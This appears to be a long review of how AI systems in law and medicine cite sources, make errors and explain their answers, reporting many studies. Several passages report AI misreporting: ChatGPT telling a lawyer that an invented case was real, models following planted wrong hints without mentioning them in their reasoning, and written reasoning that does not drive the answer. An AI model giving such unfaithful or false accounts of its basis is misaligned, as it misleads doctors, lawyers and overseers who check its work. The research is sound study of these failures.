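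HEG-TKG also repeated some errors in its sources. When the researchers planted 15 false medical statements among the stored facts, the system ignored 12, partly adopted one and repeated two. One of the repeated statements was that steroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for which they are in fact standard treatment. A doctor could trace the claim to its source, but would have to know the treatment, or read further, to see that it was wrong.

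Checking an answer takes a long time even when its citations are good. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that one answer contains 28 claims and that looking them all up by hand would take about 70 minutes. They expect HEG-TKG to cut that time by 50% to 64%, but the remaining 25 to 35 minutes is still longer than the 15-minute consultation they have in mind.

### Invented and misapplied law

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of AI tools for legal research. It put 202 questions to three commercial products that search a legal database before they answer. Some questions covered general legal research, differences between courts and changes in the law, or facts about particular cases. Others contained a false assumption that a good answer should correct.

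The researchers judged first whether each answer was correct. They then sorted the correct answers by their citations. Suppose the answer is that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage:

- The answer is *grounded* if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right.
- It is *misgrounded* if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning.
- It is *ungrounded* if it cites nothing.

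An answer counts as a "hallucination" if it is incorrect or misgrounded, a wider definition than the everyday one, which covers only invented cases. LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and the links did lead to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would also meet that standard if it linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

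| Product | Correct and grounded | Incomplete | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 17% |

"Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without citations. GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at about 350 words, so they had more opportunities for mistakes and took longer to check.

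The products made mistakes at every step after the first. Westlaw's tool quoted a nonexistent paragraph from the real bankruptcy rules. It also cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided. In other answers, it presented one side's argument as the court's view.

In one error, Lexis+ AI stated the test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The link led to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a later case that describes *Casey* and that no court had overturned. A lawyer who looked up only the linked case in a citator would have found nothing wrong.

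Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. To catch one, a lawyer has to open the source, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. Experts don't always agree on the result. A fourth reviewer independently graded 48 of the answers and reached the same overall verdict as the first reviewer in 85% of them.

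The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products have changed since, so the percentages are a poor guide to how they perform today. The same kinds of error still occur, though. Hicks reports on a recent test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

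### Fake cases in court

In 2023, Judge Kevin Castel in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. A search of any legal database would have shown within a minute that the cases did not exist.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve lawyers. National counts use different rules. Law360 Canada found 111 Canadian decisions up to March 2026, which together flagged at least 211 non-existent cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination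 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed and suspected UK cases.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin credits better AI tools for the decline and doesn't think the total is very large.

Part of the fall may be due to a delay in recording cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, of which 944 are cases from before 2026. But at the end of December 2025 the database held only 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the older cases later, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

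The database also can't show how often lawyers misapply real cases, because it includes only errors that a court noticed and discussed. In early May 2026, 42 of its 50 most recent entries involved an invented case, rule or document. Fifteen involved a misrepresented case, but only one of those had no other problem. Either AI tools rarely misrepresent a case without also inventing something, or courts rarely notice when they do. The results of Magesh and colleagues make the second explanation more likely.

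Three of those 50 entries name a LexisNexis product or CoCounsel, a legal assistant from Westlaw's parent company, as the source of invented cases. Lawyers who pay for specialised tools therefore still have to check the cases they cite. We can't tell from these entries how often the tools fail, because nobody counts the filings that cause no trouble.

### What lawyers have to verify

American lawyers had to check the sources they cited long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments are based on existing law or argue seriously for changing it. Judge Castel applied this rule when he wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The rule covers all four steps, because a decision that a higher court has overruled isn't existing law either.

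Newer guidance applies the duty to AI. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association told lawyers to verify AI output independently, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The High Court in London ruled in 2025 that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. By May 2024, more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues.

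UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The requirement that authorities exist is clear, but a lawyer could read "accurately cited" as covering only names and page numbers, or as covering what the court decided.

Penalties vary widely. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* reports sanctions of more than $100,000 against an Oregon lawyer, while many self-represented litigants in Charlotin's database got only a warning.

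### The cheap check and the expensive one

People often skip even the quick check that a cited source exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that language models had invented 146,932 of the references from 2025. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these, although software can look up a reference in seconds. In June 2026, Masnick reported that lawyers for a US campaign group had filed a brief with fake cases, then a corrected brief with more fake cases.

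Courts and publishers could stop most invented citations by looking up each one before they accept a document. No comparable check exists for real sources that don't support the claim. A language model can flag likely mismatches, but someone with the right training still has to read the source.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows how easily a lawyer can do the first kind of check and skip the second. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the defendants told the court a brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. The cases it cited were real. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with AI and had not verified the citations, and he filed a correction the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the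 firm had trained more than 200 employees to use it. According to Brinsa, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

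## Can all the evidence be true and the conclusion still be wrong?

An AI system's diagnosis can be wrong even when every finding it cites is in the patient's record and every paper it cites is genuine and on the right subject. To catch such a mistake, the doctor has to do the support check, which is harder than looking things up because the doctor must also think of evidence the explanation left out and diseases it didn't mention.

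*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested both the references and the diagnoses of one system, DeepRare. Its language model directs more than 40 tools that search medical papers, disease databases and earlier cases for matches to a patient's findings. DeepRare drafts a list of likely diseases, looks up each one to test the draft, and returns five ranked by likelihood, each with a short argument and numbered references.

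Ten specialists in rare diseases reviewed the references DeepRare gave in 180 cases, with three specialists on each case. On average, they judged 95.4% of the references accurate, meaning reliable and directly relevant to DeepRare's final diagnosis. The abstract of *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, February 2026) reports this figure as "agreement on its reasoning chains", but the specialists did not judge the reasoning. A sound paper about lupus would count as an accurate reference whenever DeepRare diagnosed lupus, even if the patient had something else.

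The specialists may not have applied the definition uniformly, since Zhao and colleagues report that some rejected references were unrelated to the patient's true disease. Even so, the specialists probably accepted most references for wrong diagnoses. DeepRare's first suggestion was right in an average of 57% of cases across the public test sets. If the 180 cases were similar, it was wrong in about 43% of them. Even if every rejected reference came from those cases, the specialists would still have accepted about 89% of the references in them.

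### What went wrong in 200 failures

Zhao and colleagues also sampled 200 cases in which the right disease was not among DeepRare's five suggestions. Three specialists sorted them by what had gone wrong:

| Type of failure | Cases | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 82 | 41% |
| Confused the disease with a look-alike | 77 | 38.5% |
| Named a related disease | 31 | 15.5% |
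| Made a factual error in the reasoning | 5 | 2.5% |
| Misused a source | 5 | 2.5% |

Going by these labels, a doctor who checked only facts and sources would have caught one failure in 20. The percentages are shares of failures, not of all cases. DeepRare's failure rate depended on the patients. Its five suggestions missed the right disease in 15% of cases from one collection of case reports and in 61% of cases from a Boston hospital.

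Each failure got only one label, so 2.5% may understate how many of the explanations contained a false statement. One patient had focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters. The diagnosis was in the list of findings DeepRare received, but the system treated it as one more symptom and suggested CREST syndrome, a connective tissue disease. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to wrong weighting. However, the explanation also cited Raynaud's phenomenon (fingers that turn white in the cold) as support for CREST syndrome, though it wasn't in the patient's list.

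### How much a finding counts

Another patient had osteoporosis, misshapen ribs, joint pain and a low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. The bone damage and low enzyme level together strongly suggest hypophosphatasia, an inherited disorder that weakens the bones. The patient also tested positive for antinuclear antibodies, which are common in autoimmune diseases but occur in many healthy people too.

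DeepRare's first suggestion was Sjögren's syndrome, an autoimmune disease that dries out the eyes and mouth. Every finding cited for it was in the patient's list, but the argument left out the enzyme and the bones. The enzyme came up only under the third suggestion, where DeepRare dismissed it as non-specific. A doctor who checked only the cited findings would have found nothing wrong, but opening the references would have raised suspicion, because one was a declaration on population policy.

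Bayes' rule shows how much the weights matter. To compare two diseases, a doctor multiplies the odds between them by a likelihood ratio for each finding:

odds after = odds before × LR(finding 1) × LR(finding 2) × …

LR(finding) = P(finding | Sjögren's) ÷ P(finding | hypophosphatasia)

This simple form assumes that, within each disease, one finding doesn't make another more likely. In an example with invented figures, Sjögren's is four times as likely as hypophosphatasia before the tests. The antibodies occur in 80% of Sjögren's patients and 10% of hypophosphatasia patients, a ratio of 8. The low enzyme level occurs in 1% of Sjögren's patients and 96% of hypophosphatasia patients, a ratio of 1/96. The odds of Sjögren's against hypophosphatasia are then 4 × 8 ÷ 96, or 1 to 3, so the chance of Sjögren's is 25%.

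If an explanation omits the enzyme, the odds are 4 × 8, or 32 to 1, and Sjögren's looks 97% likely. If it includes the enzyme but only as weak evidence, with a ratio of 1/2, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. All three calculations use only true findings. To choose between them, a doctor has to know how common each finding is in each disease.

### Look-alikes and missing tests

If a finding is equally common in two diseases, its likelihood ratio is 1, and even many such findings can't help distinguish between them. One of DeepRare's failures involved a child with 28 recorded findings, including a small head, eyebrows that met in the middle and delayed development. The system suggested Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which fits these findings very well, but the child had a disorder of the CTCF gene that looks much the same. According to a comment on the case, DeepRare's answer was the most astute one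 possible from the findings, because only a genetic test could have identified the right disease. A specialist who checked whether the findings fit Cornelia de Lange syndrome would have said yes, but would also have needed to check whether they fit it better than the alternatives.

Sometimes the right diagnosis depends on one missing test. A baby who died soon after birth had a high level of ammonia in the blood and swelling of the brain. DeepRare suggested OTC deficiency, but the baby had CPS1 deficiency, another inherited disorder in which the body can't clear ammonia. A urine test for orotic acid often separates the two, but DeepRare had no result from that test. Its explanation cited three references for OTC deficiency, none of which could replace the test: an article about high ammonia in newborns, a language model's own suggestion of OTC deficiency, and an earlier patient who turned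 out to have a third disease.

DeepRare's first suggestion was right much more often when Zhao and colleagues added genetic sequencing data. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 69.1% in 168 cases from a Shanghai hospital, and from 33.3% to 63.6% in 162 cases from a hospital in Hunan. Many of the failures without genetic data therefore probably happened because DeepRare had too little evidence. In such cases, an explanation would help the doctor more if it named the test that could change the answer.

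### Right answers without evidence

An answer can also be correct when the evidence for it is thin. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) examines tests in which a model reads an interview and predicts whether the person has particular symptoms of depression. These tests usually count a prediction as correct if it matches the person's score on a clinical scale, so a model can get credit for answering "no sleep problems" even if nobody mentioned sleep in the interview.

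For 2,744 items, each pairing one person with one symptom, the researchers rated the evidence in the transcript as absent, partial, conflicting or sufficient. The evidence had to concern the right person and the right period, so a remark about a mother's insomnia or a bad spell in college didn't count. They found that 82.8% of the items lacked sufficient evidence, but this figure depends heavily on the kind of interview. English interviews about distress supplied 79% of the items, and only 1.9% of those had sufficient evidence. Among items from Chinese psychiatric interviews, 74.1% did.

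Three small language models then made predictions for 87 items under four sets of instructions. Depending on the model and the instructions, 69% to 97% of the correct predictions lacked sufficient support. With the plainest instructions, each model got 52 items right, and 42 of those were the same for all three. Only eight of the 42 had sufficient evidence for the answer, and in six the evidence pointed to the opposite answer. About 83% of all items lacked sufficient evidence, so the models' correct answers were supported about as often as we would expect if the models had ignored the evidence, although this doesn't prove that they did.

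Requiring the models to quote the patient did not help, since they couldn't quote evidence that wasn't there. Letting them decline to answer when there was too little evidence reduced unsupported correct answers from about 49% of all predictions to between 21% and 40%. But the models then answered only about a third to two-thirds of the questions, and at least 69% of their correct answers still lacked support.

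These percentages rest on a strict standard for correct "no" answers. A "no" was supported only if the interview ruled out every part of the symptom. In the final ratings no interview did, so every correct "no" counted as unsupported. However, even where the clinical scale recorded a symptom, 76% of the items lacked sufficient evidence. Another reason for caution is that language models supplied the ratings, but human ratings of 120 items gave a similar result. The average share of correct answers without support was 79.1% by the human ratings and 81.8% by the models'. The clinical scores may still be right, because they can reflect information that isn't in the transcript.

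### Evidence for and against each option

Most AI explanations justify a single answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares this to having a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants software to work like Prudence and calls the approach "evaluative AI".

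Miller's example is a display for diagnosing skin lesions. The software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one, and the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The display then lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's location on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can then examine the other options in the same way.

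Requiring an AI to list the evidence against its conclusion directly addresses omitted evidence. If DeepRare had been required to list the findings against Sjögren's syndrome, its list should have included the low enzyme and the damaged bones. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who formed an early opinion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Trainees who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better than those who fixed on their first idea.

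But the software still selects the evidence and may discard the right disease when it narrows the list. Miller concedes that doctors who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort. The approach is therefore meant for important decisions that don't come up too often. Miller's paper reports no experiment, but *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) later found that a version of the approach made people's decisions more accurate than recommendations did.

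### Requiring the AI to deal with look-alikes

The same demands can apply to the AI's own reasoning. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) uses 2,563 guidelines and reference documents to build a profile of nearly every lung disease. Each profile lists findings for and against the disease, other diseases that resemble it, the most important tests, and the conditions for settling on the diagnosis. If a language model suggests a blood clot in the lung, for example, it has to address the imaging results and other causes of breathlessness.

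VeriDx marks each requirement as satisfied, unresolved or violated. If nobody has done a test, the requirement stays unresolved; the software doesn't treat the missing result as normal. It can then add a look-alike disease, request a test or postpone the final diagnosis, but it removes a suggested disease only if there is explicit evidence against it.

Cao and Chen tested the system on 188 real cases, releasing the information in three stages as it might arrive in a hospital. The table gives GPT-5.5's scores, where higher is better, with different parts of VeriDx switched off:

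| Version | Revising after new results | Choosing tests | Final diagnosis | Grounding in evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without disease profiles | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Without the check for look-alikes | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Without the conditions for settling | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Full system | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Full system, profiles by specialists | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

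The profiles nearly doubled the scores for revising the diagnosis and choosing tests, but the score for the final diagnosis rose only from 0.62 to 0.71. Some of the improvement in choosing tests is to be expected, because VeriDx adds tests that guidelines recommend and the experts who wrote the reference answers probably had similar guidelines in mind. Without the check for look-alikes, the score for grounding in evidence fell from 0.84 to 0.74, the largest drop in that column.

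VeriDx also relies on language models to extract claims from the reasoning and to judge whether that reasoning meets the requirements. Cao and Chen warn that an early misreading can carry through to the end. They have tested the system only on lung diseases, and extending it to other diseases would require new profiles reviewed by doctors.

Dai, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CDEG*, look for decisive evidence by experiment instead. They run an AI agent several times on the same patient and pair each run that reached a wrong diagnosis with a similar run that reached the right one. Then they add a finding the agent missed in the failed run and check whether a language model prefers the right disease. They also point out findings the agent saw but neglected in that run, and test which findings would justify keeping the original diagnosis. They store the findings that change the model's preference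 and use them to prompt the agent on similar patients.

Average accuracy rose by 7.63% on 200 hospital cases and by 8.88% on 107 cases adapted from medical exam questions. The method counts a finding as decisive because it influenced a language model's output, so a doctor still has to judge whether the finding should have had that influence.

### Flagging doubtful steps

*EviGen* pairs importance scores with exact quotations from the record. It also checks the reasoning, using a language model trained on explanations with planted errors. The model examines each step of an explanation and flags doubtful ones with the likely type of error.

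One of the paper's examples gives a child an 84% chance of an ADHD diagnosis. The explanation quotes a note that describes the boy as an "ex-32 weeker", meaning he was born at 32 weeks, and cites "very preterm birth" as a factor that raises the risk. The quotation supports the gestational age, but the World Health Organization uses "very preterm" only for births before 32 weeks. Someone who only checked the quotation against the note would miss the exaggeration.

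The researchers also tested the explanations without relying on the checker's flags. They ran 22 checks on each explanation to see whether its five quotations were in the record and whether the reasoning followed from them. When GPT-4o-mini explained predictions of death within a year, 64.6% of its explanations passed all 22 checks using the evidence EviGen selected, compared with 23.1% using the full record.

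GPT-4o judged the reasoning from the explanation alone, so an explanation of Sjögren's syndrome could pass every check without mentioning the low enzyme.

Six of seven medical students preferred EviGen's explanations to a standard language model's and to a bare list of evidence. But they couldn't see the patients' records, so they had to assume that the predictions were right and the quotations were real. The paper warns that a reader may put too much trust in "a fluent, well-cited, yet incorrect rationale", and that the checker won't necessarily prevent this.

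### Why nobody can confirm a 30% risk for one patient

Many systems give a probability instead of a diagnosis. Suppose one estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year at 30% and cites the patient's age, recent weight loss and two emergency admissions. A doctor can confirm each of these facts from the patient's record, but not the 30%. Waiting a year won't settle it either, because any estimate other than 0% or 100% allows for both survival and death.

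The estimate can be tested over many patients. If a model gives 200 people a 30% risk, about 60 of them should die within the year. The number would usually fall between 47 and 73 by chance, so 200 patients are too few to reliably distinguish a true risk of 30% from one of 35%. Researchers call the match between estimated and actual rates calibration. For death within a year, EviGen's estimates differed from the actual rates by about 4 percentage points on average, while the language models it was compared with were off by 20 to 54 points.

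A model's record should include how well it distinguishes patients who die from those who survive, as well as how well calibrated it is. A model that gave everyone the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell patients apart. In about 87% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, EviGen gave the higher risk to the patient who died.

An individual estimate is uncertain even when the record is excellent. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that an estimated risk is the rate in a group of people who share certain characteristics. One patient belongs to many such groups, such as people of the same age, or people of that age with the same heart condition. Each group may have a different rate, and none of these rates is the patient's own true risk. Philosophers call this the reference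 class problem.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, then applied them all to the same 100 patients from a hospital in Leuven. The models used the same six characteristics, such as age and tumour size, but differed in their statistical methods, in the definitions of the measurements, and in whether their training data represented patients from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. On average, they gave a malignant tumour a higher risk than a benign one in 92% to 93% of comparisons.

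Their estimates for the same patient could be far apart. With 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of the estimates for a given patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one patient. Doctors often use a risk of 10% as the threshold for more specialised treatment. On average, 11% of the models' estimates for a patient fell on the opposite side of that threshold from the majority. More data barely reduced this figure, which was 12% with 400 training patients.

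Some of this spread comes from models that a doctor in Leuven could reasonably discount, such as those trained on patients from Rome. But the researchers never varied the six characteristics, and varying them would probably have widened the spread. The large training sets were also synthetic, generated from about a thousand real patients at each hospital.

Barreñada and colleagues don't conclude that doctors should stop using such models. A model can be worth using if it improves decisions across many patients, even when another model with an equally good record would advise a particular patient differently. They recommend that doctors tell patients about this uncertainty and decide on treatment with them.

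## Must the stated evidence be what the model used?

A sepsis alert may cite a lactate of 4.1 when the model actually relied on a worried doctor having ordered the test, whatever the result. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

Fok and Weld think that if the expert can verify the answer, it matters little for a single decision whether the model used the evidence it states. They point out that people, too, often solve a problem quickly and work out the justification afterwards.

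The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), which calls for interpretable models in their place. An interpretable model is one that people can follow directly, such as a scoring sheet that gives two points for a lactate above 4 and one for a heart rate above 110, and raises an alert at three points. The explanation is the calculation itself, so a doctor can do the faithfulness check by hand. A separate explanation of a more complicated model is usually an approximation, so the doctor has to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the prediction. Fok and Weld acknowledge this objection, but cite two studies in which people made no better decisions with interpretable models than with explanations added afterwards.

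Both sides can be right, because Fok and Weld are concerned with individual cases and Rudin with the system as a whole. Suppose the hospital starts measuring lactate in every patient on admission. An order for the test no longer indicates that anybody is worried, so a model that relied on the orders will start raising false alerts. A doctor who correctly verified last week's alert could not have predicted this from the check, but someone who knew what the model used could have. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people debug a model, audit it and judge whether it will work on new cases.

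However, what the model used can also matter in a single case. Fok and Weld's argument applies only where the expert can verify the answer, and nobody can verify a 30% risk of death for one patient. The doctor has to rely partly on the model, and would want to know if the estimate depended on a diagnosis entered by mistake. In lending, the applicant's complaint may be about what caused the refusal. A bank may correctly cite a late payment when it refuses a loan, but the refusal is still discriminatory if the model would have accepted a younger applicant with the same record.

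### Removing the stated evidence

The most direct test of faithfulness is to take away the stated evidence and see whether the output changes:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and the evidence it gives.
2. Remove one piece of that evidence from the input and leave the rest alone.
3. Ask again and compare the answers.
4. Put the piece back and repeat with the next one.

The score is the share of pieces that made a difference:

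score = pieces whose removal changed the answer ÷ all pieces stated

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran this test on six language models, using 150 questions from a medical exam collection. One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and asks what else doctors are likely to find. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits a genetic disorder called DiGeorge syndrome, and listed five key concepts. Removing the jaw and palate details did not change its answer, but removing the heart defect did. Three of the five removals changed the answer, for a score of 0.60. The average score across all models and questions was only 0.233.

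A low score doesn't prove that a model didn't use the evidence. For example, a model might raise an alert when at least two of three measurements are abnormal. If all three are abnormal for a patient, removing any one still leaves two, so the alert stays on and the score is zero, even though the model used only those three measurements.

A changed answer also doesn't prove that the evidence mattered, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When Bolla and colleagues asked each unaltered question ten times, about 12% of the answers differed from the model's usual one. If the removal test used the same settings, chance could account for much of the 0.233. In the newborn's case, two of the three concepts that counted as influential were DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland. The model inferred both, and neither is in the published summary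 of the case, so it isn't clear what the researchers removed.

The score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. A simpler explanation is that a confident model will keep its answer when one clue disappears, while an unsure model may switch after any edit. Removing an equal amount of uncited text would help distinguish the two explanations.

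In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) removed evidence more precisely. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from the same collection, and told the models to support each step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out the evidence for one step at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They call this a lower bound, because the method can't reveal steps that matter only in combination.

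They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, although accuracy fell by one to five percentage points. Both can be true because the first result compares rates in groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 had answered eight questions wrong and 92 right, and removals corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than they spoiled of the right ones. Eight questions are too few to support much of a conclusion.

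*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls this study the closest existing partial solution to measuring faithfulness in medicine, but notes that it covers only multiple-choice questions. The review found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal calculations.

### Altering the evidence or the reasoning

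Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed details instead of just removing them. One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers replaced "acute" with "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B went on writing about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Other edits turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or changed the patient's age or sex. For the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the results were:

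| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

Two doctors reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found that keeping the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. It is more worrying that the reasoning rarely mentioned the new detail, and left it out even in most of the cases where the answer changed. A model might have taken the detail into account without writing about it, so the table alone doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant.

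Xu and colleagues therefore also damaged the reasoning itself by cutting it short, deleting steps or replacing decisive words. They then had the model continue from the damaged text with the question still in view. For 11 of 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Nine of the models also answered the questions without writing any reasoning first, and the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points. In these tests, the models mostly didn't need their written reasoning to reach the answer.

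That result may not extend to harder problems. Most of the models were small, and a model can answer many exam questions from memory. Developers train reasoning models to write out long chains of steps, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) attributes the models' success to writing out these steps. If so, the steps must affect the answer on at least some tasks.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning they tested "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the answer. They don't call it unfaithful, because unfaithful reasoning would also have to misdescribe what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the answer, which is all Fok and Weld ask of it.

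### Planting a hint

Researchers can also insert a hint that sways the answer and see whether the written reasoning mentions it. This avoids a weakness of removal tests, because if the model switches to the hinted answer, they have good evidence of what caused the change and can compare it with the reasons given.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to their 100 exam questions. With correct hints, all three models scored 99% or 100%. With wrong hints, the results were:

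| Model | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

The researchers' software searched for particular wordings, so it may have missed some acknowledgements. Developers train these systems to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that a model follows an explicit hint. The danger is that a reader sees a medical argument for option B and no sign that the hint prompted it. In a hospital, a referral letter that suggests a diagnosis could act as a hint. If the AI agreed with the letter but cited only the patient's symptoms, a doctor could mistake the repeated diagnosis for an independent second opinion.

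The best-known hint study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), used general-knowledge and science questions rather than medical ones. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

These rates depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It also cites a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary language models, though that study used only one kind of hint. A hospital therefore can't assume that a rate from one of these experiments applies to its own software.

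### What clinicians can judge by reading

A doctor who only reads a finished explanation can't run any of these tests. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) inadvertently shows how little a doctor can learn from reading alone. Its method analyses models that make predictions from two days of intensive-care data. It breaks a model's internal signals into recurring patterns, each tied to a few measurements and a time period, such as rising creatinine and urea between hours 18 and 30. A language model then names the patterns, for example "Progressive AKI" (acute kidney injury).

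The researchers chose 50 patients' stays and had a language model write two explanations of each prediction. One drew on the five most important patterns, and the other on a standard method's list of the 75 most important individual measurements. Four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared the explanations. Their majority votes were:

| Which explanation is better? | New method | Standard list | Tie |
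|---|---|---|---|
| At identifying clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| For deciding what to do next | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| At being faithful | 4 | 4 | 42 |

"Faithful" here meant, unusually, that the text accurately represented the analysis behind the explanation. The specialists saw that analysis and judged each text against it. They did not judge whether the prediction model had used the evidence, and could not have done so from what they saw.

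The specialists disagreed even about this easier question. One called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie, while another called none a tie and preferred the standard list in 29 pairs and the other explanation in 21. Overall, they agreed on faithfulness no more often than chance would predict. The 42 ties are therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of explanation were equally accurate.

The two methods did differ on a removal test. For one model that predicts deaths, Yeo and colleagues replaced the measurements each method had picked out with the same patient's nearest other values. On a measure of how far the prediction moved, the new method scored 0.149 and the standard one 0.086. The new method had an advantage because they had trained part of it to find evidence whose removal changes the prediction.

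The preference for the new method's concepts seems to have come mostly from their names. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions, a language model acting as judge preferred the new method in 24 cases and the standard list in 23, with three ties. A name like "Progressive AKI" makes an explanation easier to read and gives the doctor something to look up, but it doesn't show that the model relied on data about the patient's kidneys.

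### Why one person cannot detect a false reason

Doctors and software developers usually both want the right diagnosis. A lender and a refused applicant may have opposing interests, and the lender controls both the model and the explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a lender to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but tells them it is because they are wearing white shoes. A rejected guest may really be wearing white shoes, and so can't refute the explanation.

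In their proof, a bank's model uses age, which it isn't allowed to use, and refuses an applicant. The bank then invents a second model that uses only permitted information and also refuses this applicant, and it explains that model instead. The applicant can confirm that the explanation fits their file and the decision, but it would fit whether or not the bank had used the second model to decide.

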